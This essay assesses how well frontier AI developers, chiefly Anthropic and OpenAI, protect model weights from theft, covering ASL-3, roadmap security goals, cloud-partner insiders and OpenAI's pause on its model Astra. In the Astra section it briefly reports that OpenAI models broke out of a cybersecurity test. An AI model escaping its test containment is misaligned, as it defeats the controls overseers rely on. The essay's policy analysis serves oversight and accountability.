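Some of the weights most worth stealing belong to a model that Anthropic hasn't released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic uses the model heavily for coding and other internal work. The report, as quoted by thezvi, describes it as "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5. An assessment limited to Anthropic's commercial products would miss it.

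Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it.

### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can yet stop the attackers it excludes. This may well be true, since RAND also considers the highest security levels hard to reach. But Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, and it benefits if customers believe that nobody else is safer.

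The reported ratings don't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind's SL2 plan, which Nevo criticised, was a target, not a measurement of its security. The frameworks that California requires large developers to publish likewise describe plans.

Anthropic's openness also makes the comparison unfair. thezvi found some of the August disclosures alarming but took the report as moderately good news, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. A rival with the same problems could look safer by publishing less, so the absence of a disclosure doesn't show that a company had no problems.

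### Goals met, moved and still open

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and recorded their outcomes. The table lists the goals most relevant to security, as Anthropic (2026) reported them on 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| Work out what an isolated research environment would need and cost | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
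| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Find flaws in biological filters at least as well as outside hackers do | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Record all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The second goal matters most for the higher tiers, because isolation is central to SL5. In May, Anthropic postponed this goal by four and a half months to focus on more general security improvements, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some finished models in isolation "in the near future". So the project seems to have changed what Anthropic was willing to try.

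However, the original goal included simulating physical security to match the isolated network, which Anthropic says it did not focus on. A network with no outside connection offers limited protection if someone can walk in and plug in a disk. Anthropic itself graded the goal "broadly achieved", and a stricter assessor might have called it partly met.

The prototype for checking answers mainly guards against tampering. If an attacker secretly replaced a model with an altered copy, its answers would no longer match the approved weights. The check would not detect a thief who copied the weights and left the originals alone. The goal on biological filters concerns misuse. Anthropic's automated system beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, but these comparisons did not test protection against weight theft.

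The last goal in the table is the most relevant to preventing theft, but it is the hardest for outsiders to judge because the public roadmap doesn't list the improvements. If there were 50 improvements, a "strong majority" might mean 35 or 45, and the unfinished ones could be the most important. Anthropic describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own.

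The target date also looks late. Anthropic thought its models might dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It declared the related threshold met on 10 November 2026, nearly eight months before the improvements are due. The declaration anticipated future models, so the dangerous capability may arrive after that date, but probably still before the improvements are ready.

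### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it was highly protected against most attackers trying to steal its weights, including corporate spies. Critics later argued in a public online discussion that this was probably untrue because of the cloud companies that run its models. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of these companies' executives and data-centre staff can get to the machines that hold the weights, and the companies compete with Anthropic or invest in its competitors.

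Anthropic's policy excludes insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". This exclusion may or may not cover a technician at a cloud company who can open the server but has no permission to use the weights, depending on whom Anthropic counts as an insider.

| Meaning of "access" | Does ASL-3 cover the technician? | What Anthropic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the weights | Yes | The server would resist the technician |
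| Any access to the machine | No, if partners' staff count as insiders | Nothing about the technician |

An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion favoured the first meaning. He believed that the company was well protected against partners' staff who lacked permission to use the weights, but added that the judgement wasn't his to make. Anthropic said in a separate reply that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, added to the policy days before activation, addressed the critics' concerns. This holds only if the exclusion covers the people the critics were worried about, so the two answers seem to depend on different readings of the same sentence.

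Under the first reading, the dispute is technical. One participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. Critics replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. Thiergart and colleagues' finding that commercial chip suppliers don't design against physical attacks supports the critics. But someone attacking a server in a guarded building would also have to avoid being noticed by colleagues or caught on camera, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine how likely that is.

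Under the second reading, Anthropic would have met its standard, but the standard would protect much less than most readers would assume. A customer who read "highly protected" would probably not expect the standard to leave out staff at three other companies.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated the definition in the section on weight security but didn't say whether partners' staff count as insiders. Until Anthropic clarifies this, outsiders can't establish whether the company kept its commitment, even if they know exactly which controls it uses.

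### When a rule changed what a company did

Anthropic's ASL-3 is the clearest case of a tier coming before new security measures. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of 17 kinds of security measures it planned for the standard. These included requiring a second person to approve access to weights, allowing only approved software on employees' devices, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months later. According to its report on the activation, it had started early partly to learn from mistakes.

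Anthropic would have adopted some of these measures anyway. It said in October 2024 that many were already in place, and a company worth billions would eventually have bought hardware keys and central logging without a tier that required them. Limits on outgoing bandwidth are better evidence that the tier mattered, because they weren't on the October list but were among the main measures in May 2025. They also inconvenience researchers and are aimed at the theft of very large files, so an ordinary company would have less reason to adopt them. Still, RAND had recommended such limits in 2024, and a good security team might have followed its advice without a policy that required it.

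The evidence that the tier affected timing is more convincing. Anthropic had to have the protections ready when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which gave staff in different departments a common deadline. But Anthropic changed which insiders the standard covers late in the process, which suggests that the deadline affected the standard's scope as well as the protections.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. Axios also describes the company as slowing the model's release. This case is harder to interpret, but a capability threshold seems to have affected work inside the company before the model reached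 customers, which is when weight security has to start.

But the pause has another plausible explanation. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test, so its managers had an urgent reason to tighten controls whatever the policy required. The threshold may have determined which work stopped, and the incident may have made people willing to stop it. The pause also doesn't show that the weights became harder to steal, because stricter controls on a model with dangerous cyber abilities may be meant to contain the model rather than prevent theft.

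Other changes in the same period were not prompted by a tier. Anthropic closed the contractors' route to its models and set its new rules for outside evaluators in response to incidents. Companies can evidently improve quickly after a visible failure, even without a graded standard.

Waiting for an incident before building protections works poorly for weight theft, which a company can't undo and may not notice. A tier is valuable because it gets companies to build protections before an incident, and ASL-3 did this at least in part.

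### What outsiders can't find out

A company's record of thefts is weak evidence of how secure it is. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has copied a company's weights, and that one such theft in five would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 44%. The company's managers know more, but they too could overestimate its security if they took a lack of alarms as proof that nobody had got in.

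Publishing the assessments behind the December ratings could answer more questions, most importantly whether the assessments included realistic attacks on every system that holds weights. The ratings may also be out of date, since it is unclear from the published accounts whether the assessors had seen the highly restricted computing clusters that Anthropic announced along with its training delay.

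Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without tiers. Of the two companies that have ratings, Anthropic adopted a named security standard with a stated list of attackers and OpenAI used a different framework, but both reportedly reached about the same level of security. This is weak evidence that the wording of a company's policy matters less than pressures the companies share, such as competition, similar threats and the same limited supply of secure hardware. It doesn't show that tiers made no difference, because both companies had a policy that tied safeguards to capabilities, and both could read RAND's benchmarks.

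A better comparison would need the same assessors to rate several developers regularly, starting before some of them adopted a tier. It is too late to do that for SL3, but the reported ratings suggest that neither company has reached SL4. If assessors ran the same tests of each developer's defences now and every year afterwards, outsiders could at least see whether companies that commit to SL4 build its protections sooner than those that don't.
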